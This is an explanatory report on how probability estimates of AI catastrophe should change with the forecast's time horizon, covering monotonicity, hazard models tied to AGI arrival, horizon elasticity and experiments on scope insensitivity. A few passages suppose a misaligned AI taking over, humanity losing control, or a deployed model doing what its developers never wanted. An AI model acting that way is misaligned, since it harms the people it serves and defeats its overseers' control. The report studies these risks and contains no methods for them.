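# How estimates of AI catastrophe change with the time horizon in the question

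## Why the time horizon matters in a question about AI catastrophe

Over the past decade, AI researchers, forecasters, company heads and members of the public have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. By catastrophe, some mean human extinction, others the death of a large part of humanity, and others a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such an estimate is informally called P(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes, meaning roughly those from which humanity could never recover. The figures it collects range from 0%, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Grey and Segerie warn that many experts don't specify a time frame, which makes the figures hard to compare.

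The probability of an AI catastrophe has no definite meaning without a time period. Suppose a forecaster, Maria, puts the chance at 10%. If she means over the next ten years, she thinks the world is in acute danger. But if she means over the next hundred years, and expects the danger to stay constant, her estimate for the next ten years is only about 1%. In *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that "a forecast without a time frame is absurd", yet forecasters routinely make such forecasts (quoted in Econlib, 2015).

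In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists some of the things people mean by "p(doom)". They may mean that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do. King adds in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever". The AGI version has no calendar date, which can change the estimate a lot. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives, could answer 50% if asked about the period after AGI and 10% if asked about this century.

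A forecast's time horizon is the period within which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right, such as "by 2100" or "within the next ten years". The probability is cumulative, which means it is the chance that the event happens at any time before the horizon ends. A question about catastrophe "by 2100" therefore covers every year from now until then, not just 2100. A horizon with a fixed end date gets shorter as time passes. "By 2030" was about eight years for someone answering in 2022 and is about four for someone answering at the end of 2026. "Within the next 100 years" stays the same length, but its end date moves later.

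### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose somebody asks Maria about both periods, and she says 10% for the next decade and 10% for the next century. She may have made a mistake, but it isn't obvious that she has. To see why, we need to separate two failures that look alike.

One is a failure of logic. Every future in which a catastrophe happens by 2036 is also a future in which a catastrophe happens by 2126. A longer horizon that starts on the same date can therefore never have a lower probability than a shorter one. This rule is monotonicity, and it is a special case of something more general, which Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, call nesting: if one event implies another, its probability cannot be the higher of the two. Their own example comes from elections. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so nobody can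 consistently think the bigger win more likely. Had Maria said 10% for the decade and 5% for the century, no belief about AI, however strange, would have rescued the pair. (The rule does need the same event, the same starting date and the same state of mind. A person who said 10% by 2050 in one year and 5% by 2100 a few years later may simply have become more hopeful.)

Maria's actual answers are consistent with the rule, but they commit her to a strong claim. The gap between two cumulative probabilities is the chance that the catastrophe first happens between the two dates, and her gap is zero. She must therefore think that if the world gets through the next ten years without a catastrophe, it will be safe for the following ninety. Even if she rounded her answers from, say, 9.6% and 10.4%, the chance of a first catastrophe in those ninety years would still be less than one percentage point.

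How much her answer *should* have grown depends on when she thinks the danger comes. If every decade were as dangerous as the first, she would have to say about 65% for the century. If she thought AGI was far off, even 65% might be too low. A reader's comment on King's essay on the EA Forum describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align with human aims, and who may therefore give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100. Someone with those views could reasonably say 1% for ten years and 30% for a hundred, which is thirty times the probability for a window ten times as long. So an answer that grows too little is an error only relative to some view of when the danger comes, while giving a lower probability for a longer window is an error whatever one believes.

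Psychologists call it scope insensitivity when a judgment barely changes even though the quantity it should depend on changes a lot. In the best-known example, people said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group was told that 2,000 birds were at stake and offered $80, a second group was told 20,000 and offered $78, and a third was told 200,000 and offered $88. Estimates of AI catastrophe would show the same pattern if they barely changed with the length of the time window.

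*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an AI forecasting agent a rule of thumb for being "scope sensitive": a forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance in twelve months might give it 10% in three. This seems sensible for a company's bankruptcy, since one quarter is usually much like the next. It may not apply to AI catastrophe, because nobody has shown that one decade of AI development will be much like the next, and many people who worry about AI development expect the decades to differ.

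Writers on forecasting have not always distinguished scope insensitivity from self-contradiction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) connects checks on monotonicity with scope insensitivity. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates "temporal-scope insensitivity" with a person who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in each of years one, two and three. Read literally, that person has contradicted himself, which is a much more serious error than insensitivity. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which failure a writer means by the term.

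### One horizon per person, or several

There are two ways to find out whether answers respond to the horizon, and they can give different results with the same people.

In a between-respondent design, each person sees one horizon, and the investigator compares groups. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, uses this design. Its *FAQ* on survey method gives the wordings of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. One version ends with "within the next 100 years", and another is identical except that it omits those words. Each researcher saw a randomly chosen version, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters.

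In a within-respondent design each person answers for several horizons. Maria, with her two answers, has taken part in a very small one.

Asking a person about several horizons at once prompts them to compare their answers. Maria can see her two tens next to each other and ask herself whether she means them. If she had seen only the question about the century, nothing would have prompted the comparison. The instructions for the AI agent use this effect when they recommend forecasting a bankruptcy over one year, two years and five years together, because doing so consistently forces the forecaster to think about the period. People do seem to need the help. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock count "logically consistent forecasts across varying time horizons" among the skills that don't come naturally even to sophisticated forecasters, and propose practice exercises for it. So when one person's answers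 rise from each horizon to the next, they show what people think once something has made them compare, but not whether a person asked only about 2100 would take the length of the century into account. A figure from an interview or an opinion poll is usually a single answer of that sort.

Asking separate groups about each horizon avoids the hint, but because nobody answers twice, inconsistency can show up only when the groups are compared. If every person would give at least as high a probability for the longer horizon, then the median (the middle answer) for that horizon must be at least as high too, and randomly formed groups should show this, apart from chance differences between them. But people like round numbers, and when many answers pile up at 5% or 10%, a good number of respondents could raise theirs without moving the median. Two equal medians are therefore weaker evidence that people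 ignored the period than they appear to be, so it helps to see the whole spread of answers.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts reasons that if researchers in its own groups put the chance of catastrophe at 5% within 100 years, it is "presumably at least 5% for all time". A consistent group would have to agree, because extending the period can't lower the probability. But the inference assumes that the researchers' answers follow this rule, so it isn't evidence that they were thinking about the period when they answered.

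### Who answers, and why nobody can score the answers yet

Estimates of AI catastrophe usually come from four kinds of people. AI researchers are the most accessible experts. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. These researchers know the technology, but that doesn't train them in probability, and AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across different framings of a question.

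Superforecasters, by contrast, are people whom organisers of forecasting contests selected for their record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about a year. They are used to thinking in percentages and considering how much time an event has left to happen, but rarely over periods of eighty years.

Specialists in catastrophic risk, who study dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI for a living, have thought about the matter longest and also tend to have the most invested in an answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found them more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Finally, pollsters ask the public, most of whom have never had a reason to distinguish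 a 2% chance from a 5% one.

These differences can mislead anyone who compares figures across sources. If specialists were asked about 2100 and superforecasters about 2030, a gap between their estimates may come from who answered as much as from the dates. The most useful comparisons keep the kind of respondent the same and change only the time horizon.

We cannot yet judge long-horizon forecasts by seeing who turns out to be right. The largest effort to do so is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the questions have known outcomes and that the next batch will resolve in 2030. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute said it hoped to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, but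 even 2050 is half a century before 2100.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has so far given little reason to trust one person's estimate for 2100 over another's. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Waiting for the outcome would not fully solve the problem either, because a forecast of 10% is compatible with a catastrophe either happening or not happening this century. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

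We can already check whether a person's answers for different horizons are consistent with each other. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that checks of logical coherence are especially valuable where accuracy is hard to measure and the probabilities are close to zero. Long-range questions about extinction often meet both conditions. The check is easy to pass, though, since someone who answers 0% for every horizon is coherent, as is someone who always answers 99%.

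### What a flat answer could mean

If people give much the same estimate for 2050, for 2100 and for all time, there are two ways to interpret this.

Respondents may be converting a general impression of how dangerous AI is into a percentage, with little regard for the date in the question. If so, an answer of "10% by 2100" is almost no evidence about 2100 in particular, because the same people would have said roughly 10% for 2040.

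On the other reading, the flat answer reflects their considered opinion that the danger falls in one period. If AGI arrives within a few decades, and either goes wrong soon afterwards or comes under lasting control, then almost all of the risk comes before around the middle of the century, and later decades add very little.

A person who gives the same probability of catastrophe for two time horizons may think the danger is tied to the arrival of AGI, or she may be ignoring the horizon. Her other answers should differ depending on which is true. If she ties the danger to AGI's arrival, her probabilities should climb steeply over the years in which she expects AGI and then level off. Her probabilities for asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions should keep rising with the horizon, since these are not tied to a particular decade. If she ignores the horizon, her probabilities should stay flat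 in all of these cases and start to rise mainly when she sees several horizons side by side.

Someone who expects AGI in about 2035, and expects the outcome to be settled soon after, has a good reason to give the same probability of catastrophe by 2100 as by 2200. That reason does not justify giving the same probability for 2030 as for 2050.

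## How a probability should grow with the length of the window

Any standard for judging answers requires an assumption about when the danger comes. The simplest is that every year is equally dangerous.

### The same danger every year

Call the annual hazard h. It is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Suppose it is 0.1%. To get through a century safely, the world has to get through the first year, with a chance of 99.9%, then the second, again with a chance of 99.9%, and so on a hundred times. Multiplying 0.999 by itself a hundred times gives about 0.905, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the century is about 9.5%. For a window of T years, the formula is

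P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

where exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through all T years. (The formula spreads each year's danger evenly over the year, which makes almost no difference when h is small.)

Someone who answered in 2022 had 8 years until 2030, 28 until 2050 and 78 until 2100. If they put the hazard at 0.1% a year, they should give probabilities of about 0.8%, 2.8% and 7.5% for those windows, and 9.5% for a full hundred years. These probabilities are nearly proportional to the length of the window. The window to 2100 is 9.75 times as long as the one to 2030, and its probability is 9.4 times as high.

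At a higher hazard of 5% a year, the answers become 33%, 75% and 98%, and the probability over a hundred years is 99.3%. Extending the window from 8 years to 78 only triples the probability. A later year adds to the total only in futures where no catastrophe has happened yet, and by 2050 those are only a quarter of all futures. The probability should therefore grow in proportion to the window only while it is small. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, and whose answers hardly rise after 2050, may be calculating correctly.

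Unlike probabilities, hazards add up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The formula is P = 1 − exp(−H), where P is the probability and H is the cumulative hazard. It holds even if the hazard changes from month to month, in which case H is the area under a graph of the hazard against time.

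In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) infer from this rule that humanity can hope to avoid catastrophe forever only if the area under the graph is finite, which roughly means that the hazard must eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough. Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, so anyone who assumes one has to answer 100% when asked whether catastrophe will ever happen. At 0.1% a year, the probability reaches 63% after a thousand years and 99% after about 4,600.

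The rule also works backwards, from answers to hazards. If a person gives P₁ for an earlier date and P₂ for a later one, her answers imply a chance of (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − P₁) that a world which reaches the first date safely will suffer a catastrophe before the second. Answers of 1% by 2030 and 3% by 2050 imply about 2% for the twenty years between, or an average hazard of about 0.1% a year. But the hazard may vary within that period. If she expects no danger between 2030 and 2040, it must average about 0.2% a year in the decade after. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has to make an assumption about this timing when it derives annual rates of engineered pandemics from the forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It assumes that the rate jumps in some year after 2030, and the later the jump, the higher the rate must be afterwards to match the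 same forecasts.

### A danger that comes with AGI

A constant hazard suits dangers like asteroids. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls these state risks because they build up with the time spent exposed to them. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new state and doesn't generally grow with the time the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction.

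*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this to AI much smarter than any human. The risk this century, it argues, depends on how likely people are to build such a system this century and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. The cumulative risk would shoot up soon after the system's creation and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the system would be able to prevent later ones. In symbols, with AGI as the event that matters,

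P(T) = q × F(T)

where F(T) is the chance that AGI has arrived by T, and q is the chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw much the same line between the chance of extinction this century and the chance of extinction given that transformative AI arrives.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, an 80% chance by 2100 and a 90% chance that it ever arrives. If she puts q at 10%, her probabilities of catastrophe should be 3% by 2040, 8% by 2100 and 9% ever. The period after 2100 adds only one percentage point, so if she rounds to the nearest 5%, she will correctly give 10% for both 2100 and "ever".

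Each possible future in this model has at most one dangerous moment, but Maria's probability climbs gradually because she doesn't know when that moment will come. People with the same q can therefore disagree a great deal about the near term. Growiec and Prettner list published dates for the arrival of transformative AI, including 2032, from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 2047, from a survey of AI researchers. If one person thinks AI has an even chance of arriving by 2032, and another thinks the same of 2047, they will reach a given probability of catastrophe at different times. With q at 10% for both, the first should give catastrophe a 5% chance by 2032, while the second should not reach 5% until 2047. (Growiec and Prettner don't make this calculation.) Their answers for 2100 could be almost the same.

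The transition may take time. Gan describes a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would take a year and a half at full speed, and in a worked example it gives a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard into the last three months. This implies that the chance of catastrophe is about 29% before those three months and 75% by the end of them, though the calculation isn't in the paper. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 75% and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Someone who accepted all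 this and knew the dates would raise her estimate by 46 percentage points if the window were extended to include the last three months, but wouldn't raise it further if the window were extended by another century.

The model so far treats q as fixed, but many people think AGI would be safer if it came later, because there would be more time to learn how to control it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that the risk would have been about 50% if someone had built the system in 2022, and that each year of research on AI alignment lowers it by about one percentage point. Suppose Maria also thinks later AGI would be safer, and puts q at 20% if AGI arrives by 2040 and at 5% if it arrives later. With the same timeline as before, she should say 6% by 2040, 8.5% by 2100 and 9% ever. Her final figure is the same as before, but her answers now rise much less as the window gets longer.

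### A delay between arrival and catastrophe

AGI might also arrive long before it causes the most harm. Growiec and Prettner consider cases in which a misaligned AI takes over and humanity survives for a time. Humanity goes extinct later, either through a chance event after the risk has grown unnoticed, or because the AI has learnt something new or gained a new ability.

Suppose that any catastrophe would come ten years after AGI. A catastrophe by 2040 then requires AGI by 2030. If Maria gives that a 10% chance, her answer for 2040 falls from 3% to 1%. A catastrophe by 2100 requires AGI by 2090, and she might give that a 78% chance, compared with 80% for AGI by 2100. Her answer for 2100 therefore falls only from 8% to 7.8%, and her answer for "ever" stays at 9%. With the delay, her answers rise much more steeply between 2040 and 2100.

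The wording of a question can have the same effect as a delay. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could come years before anyone dies, whereas extinction happens only when the last people die. Someone who expects extinction to follow loss of control by ten or twenty years should give the two events noticeably different probabilities by 2040 but similar ones by 2100.

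### When the danger outlasts the transition

AGI may remain dangerous after the world has survived its arrival. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from advancing to a stronger AI, and the rest comes from having a powerful model in use, since every extra month of use is another opportunity for it to do something its developers never wanted. The economist Charles Jones has studied a simplified case, which *'The AI Dilemma'* summarises for non-economists. A society can turn AI on and grow unusually fast, but it faces a risk of extinction each year until it decides to shut the AI down. The total risk then depends on how many years the AI stays on.

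A small hazard of this kind adds little risk at first but a lot over a long enough window. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in 2040 and carries a 10% risk of immediate catastrophe. If there is no danger after that, the probability of catastrophe is 10% by every later date. If a hazard of 0.1% a year remains, the probability is about 15% by 2100, 23% by 2200 and 67% by 3040. So someone who gives 10% for both 2100 and 2200 implies that the world is safe from AI, or very nearly so, once it has survived AGI.

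### Is the danger temporary?

The claim that humanity faces a short period of high risk, followed by safety if it survives, predates the current debate about AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from all causes at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. He calls this "an unsustainable level of risk". If every century carried a risk of one in six, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and less than 3% of surviving twenty (these calculations are not Ord's). Ord concludes that the period will probably end within a few centuries, because humanity will either bring the risk under control or destroy itself.

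This argument gives a good reason to think that the period of high risk will be short, but it doesn't show how that period will end. To give a low probability that catastrophe will ever happen, a forecaster needs a further reason to expect humanity to survive that period. Ord's reason is that the greatest risks come from human action, so human action can address them. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects technology to bring the rate of catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. For instance, he expects wealth and technology to protect people from every natural disaster.

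In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for a coming fall in risk is weak. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Someone who expects it to fall has to show that humanity will soon learn to manage such technologies, and Thorstad thinks the usual attempts fail. The appeal to growing wisdom is vague, and when he makes it precise, it is too weak. If the world's nations united, for example, a large country that now looks after its own 5% of humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, far too small a change to produce the drop in risk that the argument needs. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only about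 one in ten thousand per century, and colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a machine that had taken control of the Earth.

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety, and risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad objects that the early version of this argument blamed the danger on consumption, when the danger from AI comes from technology, and that it assumed societies spend the right amount on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which technology itself raises the hazard and policy can lower it at the expense of consumption. They find that the hazard can still rise and then fall. In one illustration, it is 0.1% a year and still increasing, yet civilisation has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. In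 a December 2025 version of the paper, they argue that technological development can lower risk indirectly both by making people richer and by speeding up technological solutions to existing dangers. This newer work partly answers the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because the model assumes the best available policy is always chosen, and real governments have given little sign of choosing it.

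The dispute has limited bearing on forecasts about AI. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because the question is too large for one paper. People who expect the danger to end with AGI give much the same reason, so his paper neither supports nor refutes their reasoning.

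His argument also works at levels of later risk so low that a forecaster could ignore them. He disputes the claim that preventing catastrophe has astronomical value, which holds only if humanity will be very safe for a very long time. In one of his examples, the risk is 20% per century for two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.1% per century, but only 1.6 centuries if it is 1%. For someone estimating the risk by 2100 and by 2200, a later risk of 1% per century would raise the second estimate by less than one percentage point. She could accept much of what Thorstad says and still give nearly the same answer for both dates, but not for the next ten thousand years, because a risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over that time.

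### Horizon elasticity

To compare answers from different people and surveys, it helps to have a single number for how fast a probability grows with the window. Horizon elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their horizons:

e = ln(P₂ / P₁) / ln(T₂ / T₁)

If the probability stays the same when the window doubles, e is 0. If the probability also doubles, e is 1. A value above 1 means the probability grows faster than the window. The table applies this to the examples above for someone who answers at the end of 2026, so the horizons are 14, 74 and 174 years. It assumes that Maria puts the chance of AGI at 88% both by 2190 and by 2200.

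| Assumption | By 2040 | By 2100 | By 2200 | e, 2040 to 2100 | e, 2100 to 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 1.4% | 7.1% | 16% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5% every year | 50% | 98% | 99.98% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 10% when AGI arrives | 3% | 8% | 8.8% | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 10%, ten years after AGI arrives | 1% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| 20% if AGI arrives by 2040, 5% if later | 6% | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
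| AGI in 2040 for certain: 10% then, 0.1% a year afterwards | 10% | 15% | 23% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All of these people are coherent, and their elasticities run from 0.03 to 1.23. We should expect an elasticity near 1 if the hazard is small and constant, but people who don't believe it is shouldn't be faulted for giving answers with a different elasticity. High probabilities also force the elasticity down. Someone who says 50% by 2040 can at most double her answer for 2100, so her elasticity can't be higher than 0.42.

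One practical problem with the elasticity is that it depends on the date of the answer. Answers of 3% by 2040 and 8% by 2100 give 0.59 at the end of 2026, but would have given 0.67 at the end of 2022, when the two horizons were 18 and 78 years. The elasticity is also very sensitive to rounding when probabilities are low. If a person says 1% by 2040 and 2% by 2100, her elasticity is 0.42. But if she rounded to the nearest whole percentage point, her real opinion could be anything from 1.5% for both dates to 0.5% by 2040 and 2.5% by 2100, and her elasticity could be anything from 0 to 0.97. The elasticity can't be calculated if either answer is 0%, because zero has no logarithm.

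### What two answers can reveal

A person's probability of catastrophe by a later date should not be lower than their probability by an earlier date. Any pair of answers that meets this condition fits some belief about when the danger will come, so we can't show that the answers are incoherent without knowing the person's AGI timeline.

A forecaster's probabilities can level off over longer windows even if she doesn't expect the danger to pass. Suppose Maria thinks it equally likely that AI poses no danger and that it poses a constant hazard of 1% a year. She should then put the probability of catastrophe at about 5% for ten years, 32% for a hundred and 50% for a thousand. Her answers level off because she doesn't know whether the danger exists, and each century without a catastrophe would be evidence that it doesn't. Someone who saw only her answers couldn't tell whether this was the reason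 or whether she expected the danger to pass.

A forecaster's AGI timeline makes a stricter test possible. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Maria gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and 6% by 2100. With a constant hazard, 5% by 2050 would imply about 15% by 2100, so she looks insensitive to the window. But if she ties the danger to AGI, with a fixed chance q that AGI leads to catastrophe, q cancels when we divide one answer by the other. Her answers then imply that if AGI comes by 2100, there is a five in six chance that it comes by 2050. If she gives AGI a 70% chance by 2050 and 84% by 2100, her answers fit her timeline exactly.

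If she instead gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100, her probability of catastrophe should double, from 5% to 10%. She could still defend the 6% by saying that AGI is safer if it comes late, but she would have to believe that it carries a risk of about 11% if it arrives before 2050 and only about 2% if it arrives in the following fifty years. An interviewer can ask her whether she believes that. Someone who saw only the 5% and the 6% couldn't tell which timeline she had in mind, or whether she had one.

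## Experiments on whether people notice the length of a time window

The expectation that people will ignore a time window comes from research on what people would pay to protect wildlife. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Exxon expected the government to seek damages based on surveys of what Americans would pay to prevent such harm. The company hired economists to test whether such surveys were reliable. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes their experiments.

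### From birds to probabilities

For the study of birds and oil ponds mentioned earlier, the economists surveyed people in two shopping malls. The average offer stayed between $78 and $88 whether 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake, and the median offer was $25 in all three groups. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Each group gave fewer than 300 usable answers, and these ranged from nothing to $1,000 or more, so the averages are imprecise. Desvousges and colleagues don't calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups with the fewest and the most birds, but their published figures imply a 95% interval of −$21 to +$37. People may therefore have offered somewhat more for a hundred times as many birds, but not close to twice as much. Exxon stood to gain from a result like this, but Kevin Boyle, one of the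 economists, says the company had no influence on which questions they studied or how.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested before the spill that such answers might not respond to the amount of harm. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain that the story about the ponds brings to mind a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. People's feelings about that bird determine how much they offer, and the number of birds has little effect.

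Kahneman saw this as a case of attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. For example, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently, students who had just been asked about dates judged their happiness with their lives partly by how much they were dating.

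Kahneman and colleagues list similar results for other goods. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of the region's wilderness areas than to protect one. People in Britain would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. The largest response they mention is from a study of chlorinated drinking water, where a risk about 600 times as high raised the average offer from $3.78 to $15.23.

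The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the bird study into the discussion of human extinction in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases and global risks. He used it to warn that people's concern about a disaster may not grow with the number of deaths. That warning is about how bad people think a catastrophe would be, so separate evidence is needed on whether they also neglect the length of a time window when they judge how *likely* one is.

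The finding may not carry over to probability estimates. No rule fixes what a person ought to pay to save birds, and someone who offers $80 however many birds would be saved may just want to give about $80 to a good cause. Kahneman and colleagues regard these offers as expressions of an attitude. Probabilities, by contrast, have to obey rules, and many people know at least some of them. It is also unclear what mental image would replace the oil-soaked bird, since nobody has a picture of a typical month between now and 2100.

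On the other hand, people do neglect quantities when they judge probabilities. They often pay too little attention to the size of a sample, or to how common a profession is when they guess whether someone belongs to it. In the best-known case, Amos Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked people to rank eight statements about her present life by probability. About 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even with both statements in front of them, these people broke the same rule that forbids giving a longer time window a lower probability than a shorter one it contains.

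Other evidence about duration comes from how people judge past experiences. When people look back on an unpleasant film or a painful medical procedure, they judge it mostly by a typical moment and by how it ended, and its length has little effect. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make the whole experience seem less bad.

### The fall of the Assad regime

The best-known direct test used forecasts about the civil war in Syria. It came from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them into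 teams. The ordinary volunteers were not a random sample of the public either, since more than half had postgraduate training.

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner explain why the Syrian question seemed a good test. In early 2012 President Bashar al-Assad had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region, but soldiers were deserting his army and the fighting had reached the capital. A forecaster could decide that the evidence on each side was about equally strong and say 50%, without considering how long the regime had to survive. Kahneman predicted that most people would do something like this.

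The project asked forecasters how likely the regime was to fall within either three months or six, assigning each person one of the two windows at random. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

The regular forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months. If the hazard were constant, it would have a 36% chance of surviving six months (0.6 × 0.6), so their six-month answer should have been 64%. It was 23 percentage points lower. The superforecasters' 15% over three months would imply about 28% over six, and their answer was about four points lower.

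The elasticity from the previous section puts these results on the same scale as the payments. For the payments, the elasticity uses the quantity of the good instead of the horizon. The elasticities were calculated for this report from the published figures, not by the researchers.

| What changed | Change in the quantity | Change in the answers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
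| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 28% more | 0.06 |
| Risk from chlorinated water | about 600 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 29% more | 0.23 |
| Time for the Assad regime to fall, regular forecasters | 2 times | 40% to 41% | 0.04 |
| Time for the Assad regime to fall, superforecasters | 2 times | 15% to 24% | 0.68 |

With a constant hazard, the elasticity would have been 0.68 for the regular forecasters and 0.89 for the superforecasters. The regular forecasters' benchmark is lower because their starting probability was higher, which left less room to rise.

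It seems much more likely that the regular forecasters overlooked the length of the window than that they shared an unusual theory of the war. Their two figures imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would, if it survived them, have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Someone might believe this if they expected one battle for the capital to settle the war. But the superforecasters had access to much the same news, and their answers imply a 15% chance in the first three months and, if the regime survived that long, about 11% in the next three.

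The regime fell in December 2024, far outside both windows. That makes the superforecasters' figures look better, but it can't show whether they adjusted by the right amount for the length of the window. A forecaster who had said 5% to both questions, without adjusting at all, would have scored better still.

Regular forecasters also usually do better than they did on the Assad question. Mellers, Tetlock and others discuss the project's work on such questions in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). On the other questions they studied, regular forecasters adjusted their answers, but by less than they should have. So people may respond too little to scope rather than ignore it. If so, their estimates of AI catastrophe would rise slowly with the horizon, which would make them harder to distinguish from a considered view that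 most of the danger comes early.

The random assignment shows that the window itself made little difference to the regular forecasters' answers on Assad. The project had selected the superforecasters for accuracy, so the assignment can't explain what made them better. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) counts sensitivity to scope, whether of region, quantity or time, among the skills that superforecasters acquired. But superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests, answered more questions, and discussed their forecasts with capable teammates, any of which might have helped.

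Mellers and colleagues also tested how well superforecasters reason about probability on problems unrelated to world events. One problem gave the share of 40-year-old women who have breast cancer, and how often a mammogram is positive for women with and without it. Participants had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 8%. About 40% of superforecasters got within a percentage point, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Across five problems of this type, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were generally about as far off as other participants who did. Superforecasters are therefore more likely to apply the rules of probability, but most of them got the fairly standard mammogram problem wrong.

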